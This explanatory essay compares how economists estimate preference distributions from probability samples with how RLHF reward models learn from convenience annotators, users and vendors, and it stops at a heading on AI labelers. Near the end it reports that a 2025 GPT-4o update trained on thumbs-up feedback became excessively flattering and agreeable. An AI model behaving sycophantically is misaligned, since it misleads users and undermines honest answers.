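# Convenience annotators and probability samples in estimating how preferences are distributed

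## What is a preference distribution, and whose preferences does it describe?

A preference distribution describes how tastes vary across a group of people, such as how many of them care more about quality than price, and how strongly. Economists estimate such distributions from choices. They show each person a series of options, record the picks, and infer the tastes that would make those picks likely. The method is common in transport and health research, and regulators such as the US Food and Drug Administration increasingly use the results, as Buckell, Wreford and colleagues report in *A break from the norm?* (2025).

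Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots, collect data in much the same form. They show a person two answers to the same request and ask which is better. They use many such comparisons to train a reward model, a second model that gives any answer a numerical score, and then adjust the language model towards answers that score well. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and the people who compare the answers are called annotators.

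The two fields share most of their mathematics but find people differently. Researchers running a choice study usually define a population and try to reach it. Annotators are the people a developer or its contractor could hire, or the users who happened to click. An estimate of the share of people with a certain taste can therefore describe a country's population when it comes from a choice study, but only those workers or users when it comes from annotators.

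### One comparison, two people

Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to get red wine out of a cotton shirt. One answer is two sentences long, and another fills a page with numbered steps, the reason to avoid hot water, and advice for dried stains. Anna prefers the short answer and Ben prefers the long one. They weigh the same features differently, and neither is mistaken.

A choice model turns this into numbers. Let x be the list of an answer's features, here thoroughness (0 for the brief answer, 1 for the thorough one) and friendliness of tone. A person's taste vector, β, holds the weight that this person puts on each feature, and the weighted sum β·x is the value of the answer to them. People also misread, get tired and respond to things that nobody recorded, so the model adds a random term to each value and assumes that the person picks the option with the higher total. If the random terms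 follow a particular bell-like curve, the Gumbel or type I extreme value distribution, the probability of picking option i takes the logit form:

P(i) = exp(β·xᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(β·xⱼ)

Both answers are equally friendly, so only thoroughness affects the choice. If Anna's weight on thoroughness is −1 and Ben's is +1, Anna picks the brief answer with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−1)), about 73%, and Ben picks it about 27% of the time. A weight of −3 would raise Anna's figure to about 95%. The size of a weight therefore reflects both how much a person cares and how consistently they choose, and choice data alone do not easily separate the two.

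Most reward models rest on the Bradley-Terry model of 1952, which is the logit formula with two options. If r₁ and r₂ are the scores of two answers, then

P(1 beats 2) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂))

Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, show that when the score is a weighted sum of features, training the reward model amounts to a logistic regression on the differences between the two answers' features. Only differences in score affect the probabilities, so adding ten points to every answer's score would not change them. At this stage, the two fields differ in the features they use. Buckell and colleagues describe tobacco products by price, flavour, nicotine level and harm to health. A reward model takes its features from inside a language model. For the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA, these are 4,096 numbers per answer, none of which an analyst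 chose or named.

A standard reward model also has a single scoring function for everybody. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) explains that each annotator has their own values, but the reward model is trained on the pooled win probability, which is the average over annotators of the chance that each prefers one answer to the other. For Anna and Ben that average is 50%. A reward model that fitted it exactly would score the two answers equally, even though neither Anna nor Ben does.

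People do seem to differ in how long they like responses to be. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) studied what people say they want from AI responses and what they then reward. Its coding rules detected at least one request for a shorter response from 7% of participants and at least one for a longer response from 24%, along with praise of brevity from 12% and praise of detail from 32%. Participants who asked for shorter responses in their other conversations also gave length less weight in their ratings, though there was no detectable link for requests within the same conversation. Treating each person's taste as fixed is still a simplification. In most of the experiments on chatbot replies reviewed in *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026), the better style depended on the request, the situation or what the user already knew. Anna, for example, may well want the full page when she asks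 about her mortgage.

### From two people to a distribution

A mixed logit keeps the logit rule for each person and lets the taste vector vary from one person to the next. The function f(β), the mixing distribution, gives how common each taste vector is. For a person n who makes several choices, numbered t, the probability of the whole sequence is

Pₙ = ∫ [ ∏ₜ Lₙₜ(β) ] f(β) dβ

where Lₙₜ(β) is the logit probability of the option that this person picked on occasion t. The formula reads most easily from the inside out. Take one possible taste vector and compute the logit probability of each of the person's choices. Multiply these together, because the same tastes lie behind all of them. Then repeat for every other possible taste vector and average the products, giving common tastes more weight than rare ones. Estimation means finding the f that makes the sequences of everyone in the data, taken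 together, as probable as possible.

McFadden and Train (2000), in *Mixed MNL Models for Discrete Response*, define the model so that f may be a smooth curve or a short list of points. With a short list it becomes a latent class model, whose mixing distribution consists of a few taste types with estimated shares. With two types, A and B, the integral shrinks to a sum:

Pₙ = s_A ∏ₜ Lₙₜ(β_A) + s_B ∏ₜ Lₙₜ(β_B)

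In an invented population, 60% of people are type A and prefer brief answers, as Anna does, and 40% are type B and prefer thorough ones, as Ben does. Someone from this population judges three pairs of answers and picks the brief one each time. A type A person would do that with probability 0.73 cubed, or 0.39, and a type B person with probability 0.27 cubed, or 0.02. The probability for a person of unknown type is 0.6 × 0.39 + 0.4 × 0.02, about 0.24.

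Repeated choices by the same person help distinguish a mixed population from a population of identical people with a faint liking for brevity. If each person judged a single pair, 55% of the picks would go to the brief answer in both populations. Over three pairs, 41% of people in the mixed population pick the same style every time, compared with 26% of the identical people. Data that do not record which judgements came from the same person lose this evidence.

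Both versions are common in health economics. Vass, Boeri and colleagues reviewed 342 choice studies in *Accounting for Preference Heterogeneity in Discrete-Choice Experiments*, and found that 175 used a mixed logit with continuous distributions and 110 used a latent class model. Reward modelling has begun to use the same structures. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) gives each type of person a Bradley-Terry model with its own weights and draws those weights from an unknown population distribution, which is effectively a mixed logit. *MiCRo* (2025) fits a mixture of Bradley-Terry models, one for each subpopulation, and lets their shares vary with the prompt.

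### What the shares and spreads mean

An estimated share of 60% for type A means that about six people in ten have tastes near type A's weights. The share of choices that go to brief answers is a different figure, 55% in the example, because people of both types sometimes choose against their leaning. Individuals can be assigned to a type only with some probability. A person who has picked the brief answer once has an 80% chance of being type A, and after three brief picks the chance is 97%. Hancock and Buckell (2025), in *A generalised discrete mixture model to better capture preference heterogeneity*, complain that researchers often name a class after the kind of person more likely to be in it, then write as if everyone in the class were of that kind.

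In a model with a smooth mixing distribution, the spread gives the same information. Suppose the weight on thoroughness follows a normal distribution with a mean of −0.25 and a standard deviation of 1. The mean suggests that people slightly prefer brevity on average, but with this spread, 40% of them have a positive weight and would prefer the long answer. A developer who looked only at the mean and shortened every answer would make the chatbot worse for those people.

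The shape of such a curve can depend on the analyst's assumptions as well as the data. McFadden and Train proved that a mixed logit can approximate any random utility model as closely as one likes, but Train (2008), in *EM algorithms for nonparametric estimation of mixing distributions*, points out that the theorem doesn't identify which mixing distribution to use. Researchers mostly assume a shape. A normal curve always puts some people on each side of zero, which is harmless for length but makes no sense for price, since it implies that some buyers like paying more. Buckell and colleagues fitted seven shapes to the same sets of choices and found that the estimated distributions differed substantially, and that the normal curves standard in health research fitted worse than the alternatives.

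### Whose distribution it is

Train describes f as the density of tastes "in the population", but the formulas don't specify that population. The likelihood multiplies together the probabilities of the people in the data, and it has no term for how those people came to be there. Train's procedure for estimating a latent class model computes the probability that each person in the data belongs to each type, sets each type's share to the average of those probabilities, and repeats the two steps until the estimates stop changing. A share of 60% is therefore an average over the people in the data, and the same 1,000 records would give the same estimate whether they came from a random draw of addresses or from a shopping mall. McFadden and Train offer a test of whether a mixing distribution is adequate, but it concerns only the fit to the recorded choices, not who made them.

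Buckell and colleagues assume that any sample of individuals has its own distribution of preferences, and they analyse two samples recruited in different ways. One consists of 2,031 American smokers and recent quitters, whom the researchers recruited online to fill quotas for gender, age, education and region. The other comes from a randomised household survey of 367 women in a township outside Johannesburg. They fit the same mixed logit to both, so any difference in how well the results generalise to smokers, or to women in that township, must come from the recruitment.

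Survey research has terms for stating such claims. The target population is the defined set of people or uses that an estimate should describe. It can be much wider than the group researchers try to recruit from. *Report of the AAPOR Task Force on Non-Probability Sampling* (Baker, Brick and colleagues, 2013), written for the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), gives the example of the Framingham Heart Study. Its target population was American adults aged 30 to 50, but researchers recruited participants in one Massachusetts town. The sampling frame is the list or procedure from which researchers draw respondents, such as a file of postal addresses. That file would exclude anyone who doesn't live at a listed address.

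In a probability sample, every member of the frame has a known, non-zero chance of selection. If 1,000 addresses are drawn at random from a file of ten million, each has a one in ten thousand chance. Because researchers set these chances, they can account for them in their estimates. A convenience sample consists of whoever is available, volunteers or takes the job, such as shoppers an interviewer stops in a mall, and their chances of selection are unknown. An opt-in panel is a pool of people who signed up to answer surveys for pay, often after clicking on a website banner. AAPOR's *Data Quality Metrics for Online Samples* (2023) notes that some online panels recruit by probability sampling, so an online sample isn't necessarily a convenience sample.

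A convenience sample does not become a probability sample by being large or by meeting quotas. In 1936 the magazine *Literary Digest* sent out ten million straw ballots, got 2.3 million back and predicted the wrong winner of the US presidential election. George Gallup predicted the right winner with a much smaller quota sample. In 1948 Gallup and his two main rivals all used quotas, and all three predicted the wrong winner. Probability samples can also be biased. OPRE (2024), a research office of the US government, warns that low response rates can bring back the selection bias that random selection removes.

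Baker and colleagues argue that convenience samples lack the theoretical basis that statistical inference needs. They are more open to other non-probability designs, provided that the assumptions behind the adjustment hold. They also report that psychologists defend experiments on students on the grounds that people are much alike in basic processes such as memory or perception. That defence may be sound for perception, but it doesn't justify using a convenience sample to estimate a mixing distribution, which describes how people differ.

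Papers on reward modelling tend to build an assumption of random sampling into their notation. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) posits a "target population of annotators" and treats each annotator as a random draw from it. This is unobjectionable for proving theorems, but describing a dataset this way would require a defined population, a sampling frame and known chances of selection. *MixDPO* (2026) is more careful in its wording. It uses the mixed logit to let the strength of preference vary from one decision to the next, and it interprets the mean as the typical strength of preferences in the dataset.

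The habit of not saying whose preferences a reward model describes may have an innocent origin. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, contrasts the inference culture of economics, where the task is to understand the world, with the control culture of reinforcement learning, where the task is to act in it. An engineer in the control culture uses a reward model to make a better chatbot, and can build and test the model without saying whose preferences its scores describe. The omission starts to matter when someone reads "60% prefer brief answers" off a fitted model and takes it for a fact about the users.

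## How do choice studies select and weight their respondents?

For the shares in a mixed logit to describe a population, researchers have to choose that population before they collect data. They then find a list that covers it, draw people from the list, follow up with those who don't reply, weight the replies and estimate the model. *Contemporary Guidance for Stated Preference Studies* (Johnston, Boyle and colleagues, 2017) makes recommendations on most of these steps for surveys that may inform public decisions. These surveys ask people what they would choose in a described situation, such as whether they would vote for a cleaner river at a stated cost.

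### From a population to a list

Some populations are easy to define. Fiebig and Yoo, in *Econometrics of Stated Preferences*, describe a survey on what nurses want from a job, which went to students and recent graduates of nursing programmes. The population for a survey about cleaning up a river is harder to define. In principle it is everyone whose welfare the change would affect, which Johnston and colleagues call the extent of the market. It includes people who fish or swim in the river, and perhaps others far away who are glad that it is clean. Researchers usually don't know where this group ends, so they settle for a boundary such as a watershed or a state. The law can also narrow the group. In a national cost-benefit analysis, residents of other countries typically have no standing, even if the policy affects them. Defining the target population therefore partly means deciding who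 counts, which sampling techniques cannot settle.

According to Johnston and colleagues, high-quality surveys of the general population tend to use lists of addresses as their sampling frame, for web questionnaires as well as paper ones. For a web questionnaire, researchers post invitations to a random set of addresses and ask the residents to answer online. Choosing someone at random within a household remains difficult, however, and even when it works, people have unequal chances of selection. If the survey takes one adult from each address, an adult in a household of four adults is a quarter as likely to be chosen as an adult who lives alone.

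### Three ways to draw the sample

In a simple random sample, everyone in the population has the same chance of selection. This is convenient for estimation, but according to *Sampling*, Bierlaire's lecture slides on choice models, it is very difficult to do in practice.

To draw an exogenously stratified sample, researchers divide the population by characteristics other than the choice under study, such as age, income or region, and sample each group at its own rate. They do this to get enough people from small groups. In *Data Collection, Weighting, and Modeling Techniques to Estimate Unbiased Population Parameters*, Robbennolt, Pendyala and Bhat simulated a population in which 5% of people had a certain characteristic, and repeatedly drew samples of 500. When they raised that group's share of the sample to 15%, the average standard error of the characteristic's estimated effect fell from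 0.28 to 0.17.

A choice-based sample selects people by the option they chose. A transport researcher might interview bus riders at stops and drivers in car parks. This guarantees enough observations of an unpopular option. EPFL's *Sampling* slides give the example of Ferraris, whose buyers would probably not appear in a simple random sample. Choice-based sampling can also be cheap, because people who make the same choice often gather in the same place. Besides travel, Manski and Lerman (1977) list schooling, jobs, medical care and housing as decisions where people cluster. Their paper, *The Estimation of Choice Probabilities from Choice Based Samples*, worked out how to estimate a choice model from such data.

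A choice-based sample can still be a probability sample. *The estimation of Generalized Extreme Value models from choice-based samples* (Bierlaire, Bolduc and McFadden, 2006) analyses designs in which researchers select people at random within each group, so that everyone who chose the bus, for example, has the same known chance of selection. An interviewer who stops whichever bus riders look friendly has a convenience sample. Researchers who know how many people take the bus could correct the balance between riders and drivers, but not between friendly riders and the rest.

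### Following up the people who don't reply

Many of the people sampled will not answer. Johnston and colleagues list the usual remedies, which include payments, advance letters, repeated contact, longer fieldwork and trying to persuade people who refused. They warn that the response rate is a poor indicator of bias, and that efforts to raise it can make the bias worse. Bias arises when the people who reply differ from the others in the tastes under study. If nearly all of those who don't reply dislike the policy, even a survey with a 70% response rate can mislead badly. A 20% response rate causes no bias if replying is unrelated to those tastes.

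A survey's topic can affect who responds. People who open a postal survey see its topic before deciding whether to answer. Robbennolt and colleagues give the example of a survey on electric vehicles, which people interested in transport technology are more likely to complete. If that interest goes beyond what age, income and other recorded characteristics predict, matching the sample to the census on those characteristics won't remove the bias. This selection on taste can occur even when the initial sample was drawn at random. Johnston and colleagues therefore advise researchers to collect data on nonrespondents, and not to infer the absence of bias from response rates and demographics alone.

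### Adding weights to a mixed logit

The standard correction for unequal chances is the inverse-probability weight. If person n had probability πₙ of selection, the weight is

wₙ = 1 / πₙ

A respondent who had a one in 1,000 chance of being selected stands for 1,000 people, and one who had a one in 4,000 chance stands for 4,000. An adult who shares a household with three other adults, and so had a quarter of the chance of an adult who lives alone, gets four times the weight. Only the ratios between weights affect the estimates, so researchers often rescale the weights to average one. For a stratified sample, the rescaled weight is the group's share of the population divided by its share of the sample.

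In a weighted mixed logit, the weight multiplies the logarithm of the probability of the person's whole sequence of choices:

log L = Σₙ wₙ ln ∫ [ ∏ₜ Lₙₜ(β) ] f(β) dβ

The weight goes outside the integral because the researchers sampled people rather than individual choices. A respondent gets a weight of 2 when people like them are twice as common in the population as in the sample. Putting that weight on each choice, inside the product, would instead treat the respondent as having made every choice twice.

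The two calculations give different answers. In the earlier invented population, where 60% of people are type A and lean towards brief answers, the probability that one person picks the brief answer three times out of three is about 0.24. The probability that two separate people both do so is 0.24 squared, or about 0.06. The probability that one person picks it six times out of six is higher, about 0.09, because the same person's tastes lie behind all six choices. An analyst who treated three choices as six would also be too sure of the person's type, putting the chance of type A at 99.8% when three choices justify only 97%.

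In a latent class model, the average over respondents that gives each type's share becomes a weighted average.

Whether a study needs weights depends on what it aims to estimate. Robbennolt and colleagues prove that when selection depends only on characteristics in the model, an unweighted choice model gives consistent estimates, which approach the true values as the sample grows, and is more precise than a weighted one. They conclude that researchers interested in how a characteristic affects choices need a varied sample more than a representative one.

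This conclusion doesn't hold for a mixing distribution meant to describe everyone. Suppose that 80% of retired people and 40% of other adults prefer thorough answers, and that retired people are 20% of the population but half of the sample. A latent class model with one set of shares for everybody would estimate that about 60% prefer thorough answers, when the true figure is 48%. Weighting would correct this, as would letting the shares differ between the two groups and then averaging them using the population's proportions. Robbennolt and colleagues make the same point about descriptive statistics such as average commuting distance, which need one of these corrections even when selection depends only on recorded characteristics.

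### When the sample depends on the choice

In a choice-based sample the outcome itself affects who gets in, and an unweighted model generally gives wrong answers however large the sample. Manski and Lerman's solution is to weight each person by the chosen option's share of the population, Q, divided by its share of the sample, H:

w = Q / H

Suppose 10% of travellers take the bus and 90% drive, but a researcher interviews 500 of each. Each bus rider gets a weight of 0.10 / 0.50 = 0.2, and each driver gets 0.90 / 0.50 = 1.8. After weighting, the 500 riders count as 100 people and the 500 drivers as 900, which matches the population proportions.

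The researcher then maximises the sum of w ln P(chosen option) over the sample, where P comes from the choice model. Bus riders contribute to the average in proportion to H, and multiplying by the weight Q / H turns this into Q, their proportion in a simple random sample. The same happens for drivers, so in a large sample the researcher maximises the same function as with a random draw. Amemiya notes in *Advanced Econometrics* that without the weights the estimator is inconsistent unless the sample shares equal the population shares.

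The researcher has to know Q from another source, such as ticket sales or a travel census, which is often possible. Imbens (1992), in *An efficient method of moments estimator for discrete choice models*, remarks that researchers often sample by choice because they already know that one option is very rare. The weights also make the estimates less precise, and analysts need a different formula for the standard errors because the usual one assumes that each observation counts once.

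### Why a plain logit gets away with it

The plain logit has an unusual protection against this kind of sampling. Bierlaire and colleagues credit the result to Daniel McFadden, as reported by Manski and Lerman. The protection requires a full set of constants, one for every option except a baseline. The bus constant, for example, is a number added to the value of every bus trip regardless of price or duration, and it captures whatever makes buses more or less attractive than those features predict.

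Let Rⱼ be the chance that someone who chose option j enters the sample. For any choice model, the probability that a person in the sample chose option i is

P(i | in sample) = Rᵢ P(i) / Σⱼ Rⱼ P(j)

In a logit, P(i) is proportional to exp(Vᵢ), where Vᵢ is the value of option i without the random term. Multiplying exp(Vᵢ) by Rᵢ gives exp(Vᵢ + ln Rᵢ), so the result is still a logit, with each option's constant shifted by ln Rᵢ and the coefficients on price and travel time unchanged.

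In the bus example, a rider's chance of entering the sample is nine times a driver's, so everyone's odds of taking the bus look nine times higher than they are. A traveller whose true probability is 10% appears to have a probability of 50%, and one at 25% appears to be at 75%. The bus constant is too high by ln 9, about 2.2, and subtracting that amount corrects it. Someone who only wanted to know how travellers trade time against money could leave out the sampling weights. If the model had no bus constant, however, the oversampling of riders would distort the coefficients on time and price.

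### Why a mixed logit does not

This argument assumes that everyone has the same taste vector. When tastes vary, recruiting people by their choices also recruits them by their tastes.

Suppose that 20% of travellers are bus-inclined and take the bus 30% of the time, while the other 80% take it 5% of the time. Overall, 10% of trips are by bus, as before. If the researcher again interviews 500 riders and 500 drivers about one trip each, the types appear in these proportions:

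| Type of traveller | In the population | Among bus riders | Among drivers | In the unweighted sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bus-inclined | 20% | 60% | 16% | 38% |
| Others | 80% | 40% | 84% | 62% |

Within each type of traveller, the plain logit result still holds. The odds of taking the bus are nine times too high, and subtracting 2.2 from the constant corrects them. But the share of bus-inclined travellers has also nearly doubled, and changing the constant cannot correct that. Manski and Lerman's weights restore the share to 20%, with bus-inclined riders contributing 0.2 × 50% × 60%, or 6%, and bus-inclined drivers contributing 1.8 × 50% × 15.6%, or 14%.

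The same thing happens with a smooth mixing distribution. Putting a mixed logit into the formula for P(i | in sample) gives a logit with shifted constants, averaged over a new distribution of tastes that is proportional to

f(β) × Σⱼ Rⱼ Lⱼ(β)

The sum is the chance that a person with tastes β enters the sample. This tilts the original distribution f towards people who tend to choose the oversampled option. The tilt also depends on the prices and travel times each person faced, so the tastes in the sample need not follow any single distribution.

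Bierlaire and colleagues show that a related model, the nested logit, also lacks this protection. A nested logit groups similar options, so if train tickets become more expensive, for example, more people switch to options in the same group than to others. They built an artificial population of 507,600 travellers who chose between a regular train, a planned high-speed train and a car, using tastes estimated from a Swiss survey. They then drew 100 samples of 5,000 people in which users of the regular train made up 60% of each sample but 13.4% of the population. Most of the unweighted estimates differed significantly from the true values. McFadden and Train proved that a mixed logit can approximate any random utility model, including the nested logit, so mixed logits cannot be safe in general either.

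In a choice experiment, the choice that got someone recruited may not be among the choices the researcher analyses. For example, a researcher may recruit people at a bus stop and then ask them to compare several imaginary journeys. This recruitment would not bias the results if everyone had the same tastes and if whatever else led someone to take the bus that day had no bearing on the experiment. When tastes differ, recruiting at a bus stop yields too many people who are inclined to take the bus, and their answers about imaginary journeys will reflect that. The rider's weight of 0.2 therefore applies to all of the rider's answers, including those in which the rider picked the car.

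If the researcher visits only bus stops, drivers have no chance of selection, and no weight can make up for their absence from the data. Robbennolt and colleagues note that in such cases any correction has to come from a model of how people entered the sample, so it depends on that model's assumptions.

### What the guidance asks for, and what researchers do

Johnston and colleagues recommend that researchers use an explicit procedure to select people at random from a known frame that matches the population whose values they want to estimate. They say the final field test of a questionnaire should also use a probability sample from the frame. They call it standard good practice to allow for differences in taste when analysing the answers, partly because this can reveal whether selection has biased the estimated benefits and costs. The bus example suggests that researchers should combine this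 practice with probability sampling, since a model that lets tastes vary can be more sensitive to who is in the sample.

The guidance is less definite about how people should answer. Interviews, post, telephone and web forms all have drawbacks, and it asks researchers to explain their choice rather than prescribing one, though it urges caution with telephone interviews because complicated scenarios are hard to convey by voice. Recent research suggests that the method makes little difference to results, but the guidance describes the evidence as mixed and dependent on context. One review it cites covered 17 comparisons of internet surveys with other formats and found only minor differences in the estimated values. This is some reassurance about web questionnaires, but how people answer is separate from how researchers find them, since researchers can post invitations to a random sample of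 addresses and collect the answers through a web form.

Most internet surveys draw on opt-in panels, sometimes with quotas like those Buckell and colleagues set for their American smokers. Johnston and colleagues warn that even with quotas, such samples may carry unknown biases from unobserved characteristics. Panels remain attractive because they are quick and cheap, but direct comparisons are needed to measure how far their results depart from those of probability samples.

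A probability design does not guarantee a representative set of answers either. Response rates to telephone surveys have fallen, and mobile phones, caller ID and number blocking have made sampling harder. A person's chance of ending up in the data is the chance of selection multiplied by the chance of replying, and researchers control only the chance of selection. Suppose two equally large groups have the same chance of selection, but 15% of one group reply and 5% of the other. The first group then makes up 75% of the answers. If the groups differ in age, the analyst can estimate their response rates and weight by the inverse. The analyst cannot use the census to weight for how much people like buses, because it does not record that.

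Economists have developed models for this situation, but they require strong assumptions or detailed knowledge of the population. James Heckman's 1979 method estimates the decision to respond alongside the outcome and assumes that the unobserved influences on both are jointly normal. A logit model doesn't fit that assumption, because its random terms have a different distribution and are independent of each other. *Ample correction for sample selection in random utility models for choice experiments* adapts the mixed logit to the problem instead. Robbennolt and colleagues model response and choice together, and in their simulations they recover the true values when they know how all the relevant characteristics are jointly distributed in the population.

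A probability design still gives researchers more information about the people who don't respond. They know which addresses they selected and which didn't answer, so they can write again, offer more money, or compare the neighbourhoods that replied with those that didn't. The operator of an opt-in panel can compare members who accept an invitation with members who ignore it, but has no list of the people who never joined.

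## Who supplies the judgements that reward models learn from?

A developer training a reward model can buy comparisons from a vendor, hire contractors or experts, collect clicks from users, or have another AI model do the comparing. None of these methods usually involves drawing people at random from a list covering a defined population.

### Vendors and crowd platforms

*Preference Data*, a chapter of Lambert's online book on RLHF, describes how developers usually buy comparisons from a vendor. The developer signs a contract with a data company such as Scale AI, and the two agree on instructions, often in long documents that set priorities and cover awkward cases. The company then delivers comparisons in weekly batches, typically over six weeks. The early batches help to calibrate the task, and the developer expects to discard more of the early data than of the later data for poor quality.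 A contract of about $500,000 is considered small. Since the vendor finds the workers, the developer may know little about them.

Crowd platforms recruit much as opt-in survey panels do. *Human-Centered Data Collection for Machine Learning* (Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter, 2026), a set of slides for a course at AAPOR's conference, makes this comparison. Eckman and Kreuter are survey methodologists, and Gordon works for Prolific, a company that supplies online participants. They cite research showing that crowdworkers tend to be younger, better educated and poorer than other people, and to spend more time at home and more time alone. Quotas for age and education would not remove the difference in time spent alone, which might well affect how much someone enjoys a chatty answer.

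Annotators may get little training. Eckman and colleagues say that workers commonly get a PDF of instructions and start at once, and someone checks the quality afterwards. They recommend that workers first pass a "gold set", a test of items whose correct labels the developer has already decided. This works well for tasks like spotting cats in a photograph, but when workers judge which answer is better, a gold set can also remove people whose tastes differ from the test writer's.

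*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes in unusual detail how Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, recruited its early crowdworkers. Most recruitment was through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. The researchers invited workers who lived in the United States and held the platform's "master" qualification, because spot checks had suggested that the general and international workforce gave poorer data. They then reviewed the most prolific workers, roughly 20 people who produced about 80% of the data, and kept those whose conversations were sophisticated and varied. They also hired freelancers through Upwork, another marketplace, after similarly light vetting.

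These workers chose the prompts as well as judging the replies. Each worker chatted with a model about any topic, picked the better of two replies at each turn, and then continued the conversation. Someone who liked to talk about cooking therefore both asked the cooking questions and judged the answers. The published counts add up to about 162,000 comparisons. If the 80% share held throughout, the 20 busiest workers supplied about 6,500 each, and a reward model that counts every comparison equally mostly describes their preferences. The share may not have held, since the workforce changed during the project.

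Bai and colleagues did not screen workers for agreement. They hoped that varied data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would make up for lighter checking, and they mostly let workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. When they later compared the workers' choices with those of Anthropic's researchers, the two agreed about 63% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Workers could also indicate how strongly they preferred a reply, and the researchers dropped every comparison with the weakest level of preference, so the remaining data make the workers look more decisive than they were.

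### Contractors and experts

OpenAI was more selective about its annotators for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI. The researchers tested the candidates, trained those they chose and answered their questions in a shared chat room.

The screening had four parts. Candidates marked which texts were sensitive and ranked several answers by quality, and the researchers compared both with their own judgements, using a soft cut-off of 75% agreement. Candidates also wrote replies to delicate prompts, for which the soft cut-off was an average grade of 6 out of 7. Finally, they said for which topics or cultural groups they felt they could identify sensitive speech. The researchers wanted a team that could do this for many groups, but could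 not legally hire people by demographic characteristics. A candidate who agreed with the researchers 63% of the time, the average among Anthropic's crowdworkers, would have fallen below the 75% cut-off, though the tasks differed.

OpenAI's customers wrote 26,584 of the 33,207 prompts used to train the reward model, and contractors wrote the other 6,623. The researchers capped each customer at about 200 prompts, which kept a few heavy users from dominating. The customers were an unusual group, since for most of the project they came off a waiting list that had started with OpenAI employees. Over 96% of the dataset was in English.

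For each prompt, a contractor ranked between 4 and 9 answers, which yields between 6 and 36 pairwise comparisons. To save money, the researchers collected only one judgement per comparison in most cases. With a single judgement, a comparison that would have split contractors evenly looks the same as one on which they would all have agreed.

Ouyang and colleagues checked whether their results depended on whom they had picked. They hired a second group without the screening test, and this group preferred InstructGPT to the older GPT-3 about as often as the original contractors did. They also divided the original contractors into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. These models predicted the choices of the contractors they had learned from 72.4% of the time and those of the remaining group 69.6% of the time, so they had evidently not just memorised individual quirks.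 But the second group came from the same vendors as the first, and people with quite different tastes could agree that InstructGPT beats GPT-3. When OpenAI presented the model, it acknowledged that the influence of its contractors, researchers and customers did not guarantee alignment with the preferences of any broader group.

Some tasks call for experts, such as doctors, lawyers or programmers. Eckman and colleagues describe them as high in quality, expensive and scarce, and Lambert reports that developers have to book work on mathematics and coding weeks ahead. It makes sense to choose these annotators for their knowledge, since a random sample of adults would be no use for checking a proof. However, two correct answers can still differ in length or tone, and patients may not share doctors' preferences between them.

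### Whose preference does an annotator report?

In about 44,000 of Anthropic's comparisons, workers picked the more harmful of two replies because the researchers had asked them to provoke the model into bad behaviour and mark the worst of it. Their choices therefore don't show that they liked harmful replies. Instructions matter in ordinary comparisons too, though their effect is harder to see.

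Suppose Anna, who likes brief answers, takes a job comparing chatbot replies under a guideline that favours completeness. Shown the two answers about the wine stain, she picks the full-page one because the client pays her to follow the guideline. The dataset now contains a choice that Anna would not have made for herself and that reflects the client's preference as she understood it.

When the InstructGPT contractors compared answers for training, they followed instructions that put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness, but for the final evaluations this order was reversed. The same contractor could therefore have ranked a useful but dangerous answer highest for training and lowest for evaluation without any change in their own preferences. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the model was partly aligned to "our preferences, as the researchers designing this study".

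*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for annotators. In "extension", they extend the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time to decide. In the other two, they provide evidence about facts or a community's views, or have authority as representatives of the public. Coyne classes InstructGPT as extension and Anthropic's 2022 work as evidence. Under extension, it is reasonable to remove annotators who disagree with the designers and to treat the remaining disagreement as noise. A mixing distribution fitted to such data would partly measure how differently annotators read the guideline.

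Vague guidelines cause another problem. The InstructGPT instructions asked for answers that were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". Coyne argues that an annotator could take this to mean company policy, community standards or their own opinion. If half of the annotators followed their own taste and the other half guessed at the company's, a latent class model might find two types of people even if both halves had identical tastes.

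Even the design of the on-screen form can affect the answers. Eckman and colleagues report an experiment with five designs of a labelling task, in which the share of labels marking a text as offensive ranged from 52% to 59%. Choice studies have similar problems with wording, but they normally ask people what they themselves would choose, so the researcher has no correct answer to check their responses against.

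### Users

Users supply judgements when they respond to a product. Lambert describes the usual forms: a thumbs up or down on a single answer, an occasional request to choose between two answers, and public comparison sites such as Arena, where visitors vote for one of two models or declare a tie. Users generally don't have to pass a hiring test or follow a labelling guideline. They also write their own prompts, so they know what they wanted, whereas the InstructGPT contractors had to infer a stranger's intention from the prompt.

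Users who rate a chatbot's answers are among the people it serves. But most answers get no click, and clicks can mislead in the same way as survey replies if pleased and displeased users respond at different rates. Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 answers and 800 of them please the user. If 2% of pleased users click thumbs up and 6% of displeased users click thumbs down, the developer receives 16 positive clicks and 12 negative ones. Satisfaction then appears to be 57% instead of 80%.

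People who use a chatbot all day have more chances to rate its answers than people who open it once a month, unless the developer caps the number of ratings per account. Votes on a comparison site come from people who chose to spend time comparing chatbots. A thumbs up or down rates one answer without comparing it to another. Developers can train on such ratings with suitable algorithms, but a thumbs up on a long answer doesn't show whether the user would have preferred a short one.

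According to Lambert, some companies use this feedback to compare models but not to train them. OpenAI did train on it for an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. It began to withdraw the update within days because the model had become excessively flattering and agreeable. OpenAI wrote that May that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down. It believed that the changes in the update had together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery, and that users' feedback can favour more agreeable answers.

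Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off, but small-scale tests suggested that users liked it, and OpenAI sided with the users. The update included other changes, so the episode does not isolate the effect of the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, but it shows that feedback from real users can lead a developer to release a model that many users then object to. A person may enjoy a compliment in one reply and still not want an assistant that flatters everyone.

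### AI labelers

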